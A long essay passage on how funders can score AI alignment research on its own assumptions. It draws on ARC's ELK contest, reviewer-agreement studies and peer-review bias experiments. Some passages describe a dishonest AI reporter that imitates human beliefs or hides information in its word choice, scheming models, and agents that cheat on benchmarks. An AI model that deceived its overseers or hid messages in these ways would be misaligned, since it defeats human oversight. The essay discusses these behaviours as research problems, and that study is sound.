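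In a conditional judgement, the reviewer applies this distinction to research by assessing the work as if its stated assumptions were true and leaving open whether they are. Research is rarely a chain of deductions, so "follows from" has to cover more than logic, such as whether an experiment could have come out the other way. She should grant only the assumptions in the half-page statement. If it doesn't include the assumption that results about two agents extend to many, the mathematician has to argue for that.

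### Which criteria need the assumptions

Ordinary rubrics mix questions about the work with questions about its premises. For example, *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* gives a 2020 rubric for scoring projects on whether they drew upvotes, cleared up their author's own confusions, could improve the world directly and suited the person doing them. In hindsight, some of the criteria fitted research badly. It was hard to say whether theorising about the shape of prediction systems was tractable, for instance. The mathematician would score close to zero on direct usefulness however good he was.

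A reviewer who rejects an agenda's premises can still fully assess whether the proofs are correct, the experiments had proper controls, the write-up includes failed attempts, and somebody else could reproduce the result. She can also check that the claims are no stronger than the evidence. For example, if a paper uses HRAD's proof about cooperating programs to claim that advanced AI systems will cooperate, she can mark it down without taking a view on advanced AI, because the theorem covers only programs of a particular kind.

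Other criteria make sense only if the reviewer grants the assumptions. One is whether the researcher's proxy, the thing he measures or defines, is a good stand-in for the problem the agenda addresses. Suppose a researcher trains a small model that deceives people. A reviewer who rejects continuity would give every such study the same low mark, but one who grants it can tell the studies apart. A model that picked up deception as a side effect of training is a better proxy than one that learned from scripted lies.

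She can also ask whether the work addresses the agenda's bottleneck, the step in its reasoning that most needs attention. In the mathematician's statement, much depended on whether clearer concepts help people fix machine learning systems. If he agrees that this question is far from settled and then spends three years extending a theorem from two agents to many, he is neglecting the bottleneck. The reviewer should also judge his pace by the agenda's assumptions, because agendas expect different speeds. She can ask what a good researcher would finish in three years on the same problem and budget, and compare him with others who do similar work.

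Granting an agenda's assumptions doesn't help us judge its importance, because those assumptions include the claim that the work will reduce risk. Every agenda is important on its own terms. *How do we know that good research is good*, an essay on LessWrong, describes why this is hard to avoid. People usually call research good because it worked, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so "good alignment research" can only mean research that people predict will help. The essay compares this to Google's PageRank, since the opinions of researchers whom others respect count for more. One reader objected that people who multiply 67 by 23 in their heads will reach the same answer by checking each other's reasons, whoever is respected, and thought that alignment should work this way too. Researchers can check a proof this way, but judgements of importance still depend heavily on whose forecasts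 people trust.

### A contest with fixed assumptions

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), announced a contest in early 2022 in which entrants had to work from someone else's assumptions. ARC was then a small theory group made up of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to answer honestly when it knows something that people can't check.

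In ARC's example, an AI system runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People also train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about the vault, and reward answers that match their own judgement in cases simple enough for them to understand. The reporter could learn to translate what the system knows into honest answers, or it could learn to simulate a person and say whatever someone watching the camera would believe. Both strategies earn full reward in training, and their answers differ only when something fools the watcher, such as a fake image in front of the camera.

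ARC listed nine assumptions about the hardest version of this problem. One is that the AI's picture of the world can be arbitrarily more complex than the human one. Another is that there may be no later check that would reveal that somebody had tampered with the camera. A proposed training method had to work even if all nine held, unless the entrant argued that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. Arguing that they were unlikely wasn't enough. ARC said that such situations might or might not come up in practice.

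An entry earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. When ARC published a counterexample to one entry, later entries had to handle it too.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a final total of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for $274,000 in all.

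The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for giving answers that a second AI finds useful. A dishonest reporter can beat the simplest version by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave those entries only an honourable mention. Other entrants limited the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To beat these versions, a reporter has to hide information in facts that the observations don't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. ARC called this a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes. It was judging how much more it had to assume to defeat each proposal, and someone could judge that without believing any of the assumptions. One of the winners was Abram Demski, whose work at MIRI starts from quite different questions.

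The judging was still partly subjective. ARC said that it made many fuzzy decisions, that its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Some counterexamples had the same structure as an old one but were technically different, and ARC found it unclear whether these entries deserved a prize.

Fixed assumptions can also exclude good ideas. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people share. Another commenter replied that this might work in practice if it didn't reduce performance much and developers cooperated. But the idea didn't qualify, because ARC wanted a method that would stay competitive with developers who didn't accept the performance loss. ARC's judges also had an easier job than the foundation's reviewer,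 because they had chosen the assumptions and thought the worst case worth studying.

### Two works on one score sheet

The sheet below gives illustrative scores for ARC's theoretical report on ELK and for Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers. In this example, the person scoring ARC's report thinks planning for the worst case is a mistake, and the person scoring the experiment doubts continuity. Scores run from 1 to 5, and 3 means solid work by a competent researcher.

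| Criterion | ARC's report on ELK | Chen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| *Scored without granting anything* | | |
| Correctness | 4: readers queried one word and one footnote | 4: gains held on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen |
| Controls | 4: counterexamples describe concrete cases | 3: humans had one attempt, agents about 150 |
| Reporting of failures | 5: ARC gives a counterexample to each of its own strategies | 5: counts the agents' attempts to cheat |
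| Reproducibility | 4: outsiders reached many of the same ideas | 4: small open models and short training runs |
| Claims match evidence | 5: calls the worst case unsolved and possibly rare | 4: limits the result to well-understood failures |
| *Scored with the assumptions granted* | | |
| Quality of the proxy | 4: the vault separates knowing from telling | 3: the last experiment optimised the score it reported |
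| Work on the agenda's bottleneck | 4: a solution would make other problems easier | 3: tests only failures that people can already measure |
| Pace | 3: clear counterexamples, no solution | 4: fixes for ten failures within days |
| *Not scored here* | | |
| Importance | – | – |

The contest accidentally tested whether the reasoning in a theoretical report could be reproduced. ARC found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much people would converge. So readers could follow the reasoning well enough to arrive at the same ideas independently. But in *Consider trying the ELK contest*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead the funder Open Philanthropy, urged people to enter while warning them that the report was extremely dense and that most would spend over half their time working out the rules. He had asked why some basic steps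 wouldn't solve the problem. ARC had assumed readers would see why, and it revised the report to explain.

The vault gets a 4 as a proxy because it isolates the situation ARC worries about, where one system knows something and another has to be told. But one group of readers found the robber confusing, since the robber is an outside enemy and the real concern is that the AI itself will fool people.

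On the bottleneck, Karnofsky reports ARC's argument that an honest reporter would make many other problems easier, because people could ask it whether they had missed anything that would change their minds. Chen and colleagues' experiment rates lower, even if we grant Leike's assumptions, because the hardest part of his plan is trusting AI systems with work that people can't easily check, and the experiment doesn't address most of that problem.

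The reviewer shouldn't add up the marks in a column, because a 5 for honest reporting doesn't make up for a false theorem, and a total would hide how many marks depend on assumptions she rejects. The second half of each column is also less reliable than the first.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They ask whether AI agents can take over alignment research, but much of what they say about checking research also applies to human work. Following Leike, they place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on. Deciding what a paper's results imply is one of their examples of a fuzzy task, where clear criteria are lacking and reasonable experts may disagree.

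Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. They mention the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. It was widely accepted in the nineteenth century without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

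Alignment has many such tasks because researchers can't observe what they care about most. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up, but an alignment researcher can't deploy a dangerous system to see whether it does harm. Alignment researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or deliberately misaligned models, and then judge what these reveal about the real thing. The proxy row of the score sheet covers this judgement.

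Tasks that look crisp also contain fuzzy decisions. When AI agents automatically probe a model for bad behaviour, a person or an AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read the transcripts and how to present the results. So a dissenter can't grade controls as objectively as proofs. She can check whether there was a control group, but she may disagree with the researcher about whether it was the right one.

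In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some fields have a number to improve. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, the questions are less clear, but experiments and mathematics usually settle them in the end, and he thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. He considers the record there weak. He quotes Yudkowsky, who complained that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right.

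Carlsmith's distinction between normal science and conceptual research is different from the distinction between experiments and theory. He notes that people have done fairly well at checking mathematics, even without computer verification. But much of what formal alignment work contributes is the formalisation itself, meaning a precise definition of an intuitive idea, and no proof can establish that a definition captures the idea. The mathematician's theorems about self-reasoning might all be correct while his definition of self-reasoning leaves out what matters. The reviewer can score the theorems with confidence, but her score for the definition is much more likely to reflect her doubts about the agenda.

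Experiments also require conceptual judgment once the results are in. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. An expert can accept every number in the experiment and still misjudge its relevance. Carlsmith expects most experimental alignment work to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. That seems right for judging whether an experiment supports its own conclusion, but less so for judging what it implies about systems that nobody has built.

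Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. When the work itself is hard to judge, the process matters more. The reviewer could ask the mathematician which definitions he dropped and why. She could also look at how he responded when a colleague found a counterexample. This gives her some evidence about his judgement, but she can't be sure that someone who is careful with proofs is equally careful with concepts. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training AI agents on research tasks that are easy to check. Measuring how well the skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check requires being able to evaluate those tasks.

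A researcher's scores should also be combined differently from an agenda's. Suppose a researcher has written ten good papers that all rely on one assumption. The papers are ten pieces of evidence that he works well, but they aren't ten independent reasons to think his agenda will reduce risk. If each paper had an independent 50% chance of being irrelevant, the chance that all ten were irrelevant would be 1 in 1,024. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, that chance is at least 50%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that anyone who combines many studies into one safety assessment can wrongly treat them as independent evidence, even when each study is correct.

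### Scoring execution first

The reviewer should fill in the score sheet before she decides how likely the agenda's assumptions are. She needs the agenda's chain of claims at the start, because she can't judge a proxy without knowing what it stands for, but she can leave the column of probabilities blank. Experiments on reviewers suggest that people find more faults in work whose conclusions they dislike. A reviewer who has just written "5%" next to an agenda may go looking for mistakes in the proofs, or may skim them because they no longer seem to matter. If she scores the proofs first, she has a record that she would have to change openly.

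Judging the work on its own assumptions can also save time. If the main theorem is false, or the experiment had no control group, the foundation may not need her opinion on the future of AI.

The most obvious drawback of this approach is the time it takes. Checking a long proof can take an expert several days, and the funder may then reject the proposal for reasons that were clear from the first page. A funder with hundreds of applications can't do this for all of them. It can reject some early because nobody on the panel, including those who share the agenda's assumptions, thinks the work would help. That is a better filter than one reviewer's disbelief, though it requires a panel with different views.

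Relevance also determines which errors matter. A gap in a proof is serious if the agenda depends on that lemma, but may be harmless in a side result. A reviewer who ignores the purpose of the work may spend most of her effort on errors that don't matter. Reading the chain of claims first makes this less likely, but she may still misjudge which lemma is essential.

Scoring execution first can also bias a reviewer's estimates for the agenda. After two days with an elegant proof, she may feel that something so well made must be useful. A foundation can prevent this by asking someone else to estimate the probabilities without seeing the scores. If it has only one reviewer, she can write and seal her estimates before she opens the application. The proof then can't influence her estimates, but her opinion of the agenda may influence how she scores the proof, so neither order avoids both biases.

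### The careful astrologer

An astrologer could do well on this score sheet. She calculates the positions of the planets correctly, follows a published method for reading birth charts, keeps a list of the readings that went wrong and says at the top of every page that her conclusions hold only if the planets influence character. If a reviewer grants that assumption, a birth chart is a reasonable proxy for character. She might also work on one of her field's bottlenecks, such as clients who don't know the hour of their birth. Her work would fall short only on importance, which the sheet lists but doesn't score.

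One reply is that the foundation was never supposed to use the sheet alone to decide who gets money. It also has to estimate how likely the assumptions are, and for astrology that estimate is close to zero. This works for astrology because people have good evidence against its premise, but nobody has comparable evidence about how hard alignment is or how valuable theory is. The reviewer's estimates of those span wide ranges, and the assumptions of an agenda no better founded than astrology could fall within them. She needs some evidence about whether an agenda's assumptions are worth granting.

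The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test that might help here, which is to judge whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of commitments that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of secondary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. The adjustments are progressive if they lead to new predictions that hold up, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), part of his motivation was that good scientists often kept a theory after a prediction failed, so requiring them to abandon it would make too much of the history of science look irrational.

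When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers in the 1840s kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be and found Neptune close to that spot. An astrologer whose reading fails may also appeal to an influence she had overlooked. But the astronomers' proposal correctly predicted something nobody had seen, and astrologers have not made a prediction of that kind in many centuries.

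A reviewer can use Lakatos's test to rule out astrology without first rejecting its premise. The test also works for alignment agendas that have consequences for current systems. Chen and colleagues' proposal to forecast the failures of the next AI generation would be such a test for people who believe in continuity.

Theoretical ideas sometimes become testable later. Carlsmith's examples include debate, a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. No AI systems were good enough to test it on then, but some are now. He also notes that Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance that people could evaluate by its predictions. A reviewer can therefore ask whether any ideas from an older theoretical agenda have become testable, and how they did when tested.

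Lakatos also described a version of this test for mathematics. A mathematician faced with a counterexample to a conjecture can redefine the terms to exclude it, or he can work out why it arose and prove something better. If the foundation's mathematician has changed his definition of an agent four times, the reviewer can check whether each change led to theorems he couldn't have stated before.

In ARC's contest, whenever an entry survived all the listed counterexamples, ARC could defeat it by adding another pessimistic assumption. This was a fair way to defend ARC's claim that no known method works in the worst case, but it would look like an excuse for avoiding refutation if ARC had been claiming that real AI systems will deceive their overseers. The reviewer should check that an agenda's supporters don't start with the worst-case claim and later use the results as evidence for the claim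 about real systems. Karnofsky saw ARC's quick verdicts as protection against "fake progress", meaning years spent writing down insights that only seem important. The verdicts do rule out ideas that fail under ARC's own assumptions, but they can't show whether those assumptions hold for real AI systems.

Lakatos's test is much less useful for judging predictions about systems that don't exist. People who expect Soares's sharp left turn and people who don't may predict much the same results from this year's experiments. If so, an agenda based on the turn would have no successful new predictions. A lack of successes is strong evidence against astrology, which has made many testable predictions, but weak evidence against an agenda that couldn't have made any yet. Researchers also can't simply wait for more evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing corrects bad judgement in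 physics, but that in alignment an overoptimistic assessment could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

The verdict can also depend on what counts as the programme. *The AGI Mirage*, a LessWrong essay, applies the test to the whole idea of artificial general intelligence and calls it degenerating because people keep changing the definition to fit what current systems do. It concludes that much alignment work has an unstable foundation. But a changing definition is a bad sign only if the changes never lead to successful predictions, and a study of how to stop a chatbot flattering its users doesn't need a definition of general intelligence. The reviewer should apply the test to the chain of claims the researcher endorsed.

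Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, since it can recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the test then never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a failing programme, as long as he is honest about its record, but thought that journals and funders were entitled to turn him down. The foundation can likewise credit an applicant's honesty while doubting his programme. Suppose the mathematician writes in his application that, after ten years, no engineer has used his field's concepts to find a fault in a real model. The reviewer can lower her estimate for that link and still give him a 5 for reporting failures.

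## How far reviewers keep quality apart from agreement

The reviewer has to keep two judgements apart to give a researcher a 5 for honesty while lowering her estimate for his programme. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether scientists can do this, mostly by showing reviewers the same methods with different results. They have usually found that people rate work as better done when it matches what they already believe, which is known as an agreement effect. The experiments described below used papers on child psychology, orthopaedics and telepathy. The closest evidence from alignment comes from two recent datasets in which several people judged the same proposals or arguments.

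### Ten empirical researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experienced safety researchers agree about which research proposals are good. They worked within the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and wanted to test whether AI models could judge proposals. This required a set of comparisons on which people agree, which was hard to get.

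Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the fellowship. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred a question that might have led to each one. They edited the list, added questions of their own and kept 45. The model then wrote three short proposals for each question, 135 in all.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals, four to each question. They gave each proposal three scores from 1 to 5: "high-level" (the problem, research question and deliverable), approach (the plan of work) and overall. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Then they discussed their differences in pairs for an hour and revised their scores.

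Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Those two had not taken part in the researcher's conversation, so partners who gave in to each other would not raise measured agreement.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
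| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

People who chose at random would agree half the time, so the researchers as a group did about as well as chance, and discussion didn't change that. Only the confident judgements improved. They made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, and one researcher made about half of the confident ones. Where a confident rater's scores for two proposals also differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, but there were fewer than 20 such comparisons.

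Researchers who agree only 53% of the time may still each be doing better than guessing. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to a p of about 62%, and agreement of 68% to a p of 80%. One reviewer's preference would therefore carry some information, but a foundation that relied on it would often fund the worse proposal. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer, but some of the disagreements look more like differences in what people value.

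The proposals were also fairly similar in quality. Of 1,071 overall scores, 776 were a 2 or a 3. Good judges will disagree a lot about work of nearly equal quality, so a panel comparing a strong application with a weak one should do better than these figures suggest.

### Why the ten disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions. Another model, Claude Fable 5, summarised 129 disagreements, listed causes and assigned each disagreement a main cause.

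| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
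| Other | 19% |

The percentages are rough, because a model sorted the disagreements and a disagreement can have more than one cause. Still, misreading, confusing text and unfamiliar literature account for about a third of the cases, and a better-chosen reviewer, or more than six minutes to read and score a proposal, could prevent most of those.

Different expectations and weights account for another 44%, and careful reading won't remove them. In one discussion, a researcher gave her top ranking to a proposal about whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because this was a simple and basic thing to check. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing work which found that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

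The expectations in the table's first row are small-scale versions of the continuity assumption. Researchers who agree that experiments on current models are worth doing still disagree about whether a particular technique will work on the next model. A reviewer who accepts "continuity" in general may therefore have accepted less than she thinks, so the half-page statement of an agenda's assumptions should name the techniques and systems it covers.

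### What the TASTE scores can't settle

Baig and colleagues asked for separate scores for the question and the approach, but their agreement figures use only the overall score, so those figures don't show whether people can tell a well-chosen question from a well-planned project. Their instructions also described the two narrower scores as "relatively less important" and included a sketch with a note that the approach score typically correlates with the score for the research question. That note gave raters a reason to keep the two scores close together.

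A funder might also copy other instructions the raters received. They were told to imagine themselves as mentors choosing projects for two fellows with four months and $15,000 a month for computing. They were also told to ignore faults that are easy to fix later, such as the choice of dataset, and to leave proposals tied when they had no real preference.

All the raters did empirical work, and so did the people who wrote the original proposals, which covered AI control, model organisms and ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. The study therefore provides little evidence about disagreement between empirical researchers and theorists, but it gives a baseline. If empirical researchers agree with each other about empirical proposals barely more often than chance, a theorist's low score for one of those proposals is weak evidence of prejudice. Showing prejudice would require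 evidence that agreement is lower between the two camps than within them, and it can't fall much below 53% unless the camps systematically prefer opposite things.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a confident rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92, and agreement there was 83%. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

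### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, study conceptual questions, where, as Carlsmith noted, people can only argue and never get to see the answer. They think arguments on such questions are easier and less contentious to judge than conclusions, especially when the reader can see what an argument responds to.

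In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it gives no sensible advice when infinite amounts of good are at stake. If Alice limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and convinced utilitarians and convinced opponents can both see that. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, though people on both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Judging alignment research conditionally on its assumptions depends on similar agreement between people who dispute those assumptions.

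The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and other topics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including these three:

- Centrality is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack turned out to be false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
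- Correctness is how much of what the critique says is true.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the premise about what she believes already contains a moral claim. Three raters gave this critique a centrality of 1, because the argument would fail if the critique were right, but strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, because what someone believes is a matter of fact. According to another, the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and all three raters gave that critique a strength of 1. A rater can score both critiques without deciding whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

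### How closely the raters agreed

To test how much raters agreed with each other, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters first scored alone, then discussed their differences in writing and in seven or eight hours of meetings. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because someone else disagreed.

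Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as far apart as possible. Half of this distance comes from the overall score, and most of the rest comes from correctness, clarity and the product of strength and centrality. Before discussion, each rater's scores were on average between 0.08 and 0.13 from the group's final average. After discussion, they were between 0.06 and 0.07 from it. The average distance for GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.17. The group average includes each rater's own final scores, which makes the human distances look somewhat smaller than they are.

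In the result most relevant to reviewing, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. A reviewer makes the same separation when she rejects an agenda but scores it fairly. However, Cooper and colleagues report this for a single critique and give no figure, and the agreement came after hours of discussion, which few grant panels would have time for.

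Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters couldn't accept each other's reading of a text. In another, they disagreed about whether the author of a position had already allowed for the objection. The third was about the strength of a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it is odd to call someone whose government removes their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not someone born without legs. Raters' scores for its strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

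Cooper and colleagues say that people's reactions to such examples are often closely related to the conclusions they favour. So agreement can still influence a reviewer's judgement through their intuitions, even when they try to judge only the argument. Debates about alignment also rely on such examples. Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution probably seems stronger to a reader who already thinks alignment is hard.

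Cooper and colleagues found that conclusions caused much less disagreement among raters than interpretation did. Raters differed over what a vague critique meant, what a position was claiming, and how much background knowledge to assume. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results, and there are reasons to expect that. Emery Cooper made 946 of the 1,458 ratings, about 65%, so most critiques have only one rater and disagreement over them can't be measured. The raters in the test were four of the paper's authors and two colleagues, who shared a long rubric. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the critiques that Cooper rated, and his scores differed from her first scores by 0.14 on average.

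### When two scores describe one fault

Cooper and colleagues also had trouble keeping strength and centrality apart. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it fails a certain criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater may think the critique attacks the heart of the position and fails, and so give it high centrality and low strength. Another may think it proves its point about the criterion but that the point hardly matters, and so give it low centrality and high strength. Both have understood the critique and agree about how much damage it does. Such cases were so common that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to settle them and compared only the product of the two scores.

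A reviewer who scores execution and assumptions separately will meet the same ambiguity. Suppose the mathematician's definition of an agent leaves out learning. One reviewer calls this a bad definition and takes a mark off for execution. Another says the definition suits the agenda's aims but lowers her estimate of how likely the agenda is to help with real systems. The foundation shouldn't let a reviewer do both, because that would count one fault twice.

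### The same methods with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran what was apparently the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing. He asked 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strongly behaviourist publication, to review a short paper. At the time, behaviourists were energetically denying other psychologists' claim that rewarding a child for an activity makes the child lose interest in it once the rewards stop.

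The paper described an invented experiment on the question, in which preschool children got toys for solving puzzles. Mahoney wrote one introduction and one methods section, and an editor at the journal confirmed that they met its standards. Mahoney then varied the results. In the version one group of reviewers saw, rewarded children stayed interested afterwards, as a behaviourist would expect. In another group's version, he swapped the labels on two curves, so that the rewards seemed to do harm. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous ones. He got 67 reviews back.

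| Average score, from 0 to 6 | Results fit the reviewers' view | Results contradict it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers in all the groups thought the topic was important, but they disagreed about the methods, even though the methods were the same. One reviewer who saw the unwelcome results wrote that there were so many problems it was hard to know where to begin, while one who saw the welcome results found little to criticise.

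Mahoney had also made an accidental error in the methods section, which divided eight children at random into groups of three, an impossibility. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results pointed this out, against 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome results and 5 of the 14 who saw none. It may be rational to check a surprising result somewhat harder, but the error was in every version. So the agreement effect does at least as much harm through friendly reviewers as through hostile ones. A reviewer who dislikes the mathematician's agenda may be the best person for the foundation to ask for a list of errors in his proofs, even if her overall score deserves less weight.

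These numbers come from groups of 12 to 14 people. The gap in methodology scores is statistically significant when Mahoney compares the two groups directly, but a test across all five groups finds no significant difference. Reviewers also gave the methods low scores, 2.5 and 2.7, when the results were ambiguous, so they marked papers down for unclear results as well as unwelcome ones. Mahoney tested only behaviourists. If critics of behaviourism had also reviewed the paper and preferred the other version, it would be much clearer that agreement was the cause.

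Later experiments have used the same design. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, identical except for whether the treatment made a difference. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend it, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors. A more recent experiment with reviewers at a psychology conference found a smaller effect. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes that preference for positive results as real but not huge. Both experiments measure a preference for positive findings, which overlaps with agreement but isn't the same thing.

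### Scientists on both sides of a dispute

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found in a laboratory experiment that advanced graduate students in the sciences judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The size of the effect depended on how strongly they held those beliefs. Koehler found the effect again in a survey of practising scientists who disagreed about whether extrasensory perception exists.

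Ersby (2013) gives details of the survey in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post about parapsychology. Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists, of whom about 74 (38%) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom about 39 (30%) replied. Each respondent assessed an invented "ganzfeld" study, a telepathy test in which someone in mild sensory isolation tries to identify a picture that another person is looking at. Koehler varied the study's results and its quality. The better version, for example, had a sounder method of randomisation and judges who didn't know the right answer.

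Both groups rated the study more favourably when its results agreed with their views. The sceptics did this somewhat more than the parapsychologists, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). With about 39 sceptics spread over four versions, roughly ten for each, the survey couldn't have detected a modest difference between the groups.

Koehler also asked for written comments. Most comments on every version were negative, and good studies didn't attract significantly fewer negative comments than bad ones. But the sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Ersby finds this odd, given how much the results had affected the sceptics' scores, and suggests that people who had given a low mark may have been unable to justify it in detail. If so, it would be useful for funders to ask for the specific faults behind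 each low score and notice when a reviewer can't supply any. But this is one reader's guess about a small sample.

Other research suggests how the effect comes about. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, similarly found that people reading about gun control and affirmative action argued against the points they opposed and accepted the others without much thought. That fits the 10 of 14 reviewers who caught Mahoney's error. Telling reviewers to be fair may therefore not help much, since a reviewer who looks hard for mistakes in work she distrusts may feel she is being careful.

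### Panels that judge by the applicant's standards

University funding panels often have to judge work whose premises some of their members reject. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) uses 81 interviews to study how panellists in the social sciences and humanities do this. Scholars in those fields disagree about what counts as knowledge, much as alignment researchers disagree about what counts as evidence. The panellists thought it fair to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline. For example, an economist who prefers statistical tests would ask whether an anthropologist's plan to live in a village for a year is good anthropology. A common recommendation is instead that panellists translate their own standards into general criteria that everyone can accept.

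This is conditional judgement, and it seems to be an ordinary norm among people who review for a living. But interviews show what panellists think they ought to do, and perhaps what they believe they do. They are much weaker evidence about whether panellists' own preferences affect their scores. Mahoney asked his reviewers to predict how closely they would agree on methodology. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they predicted 0.69, and the actual figure was 0.03.

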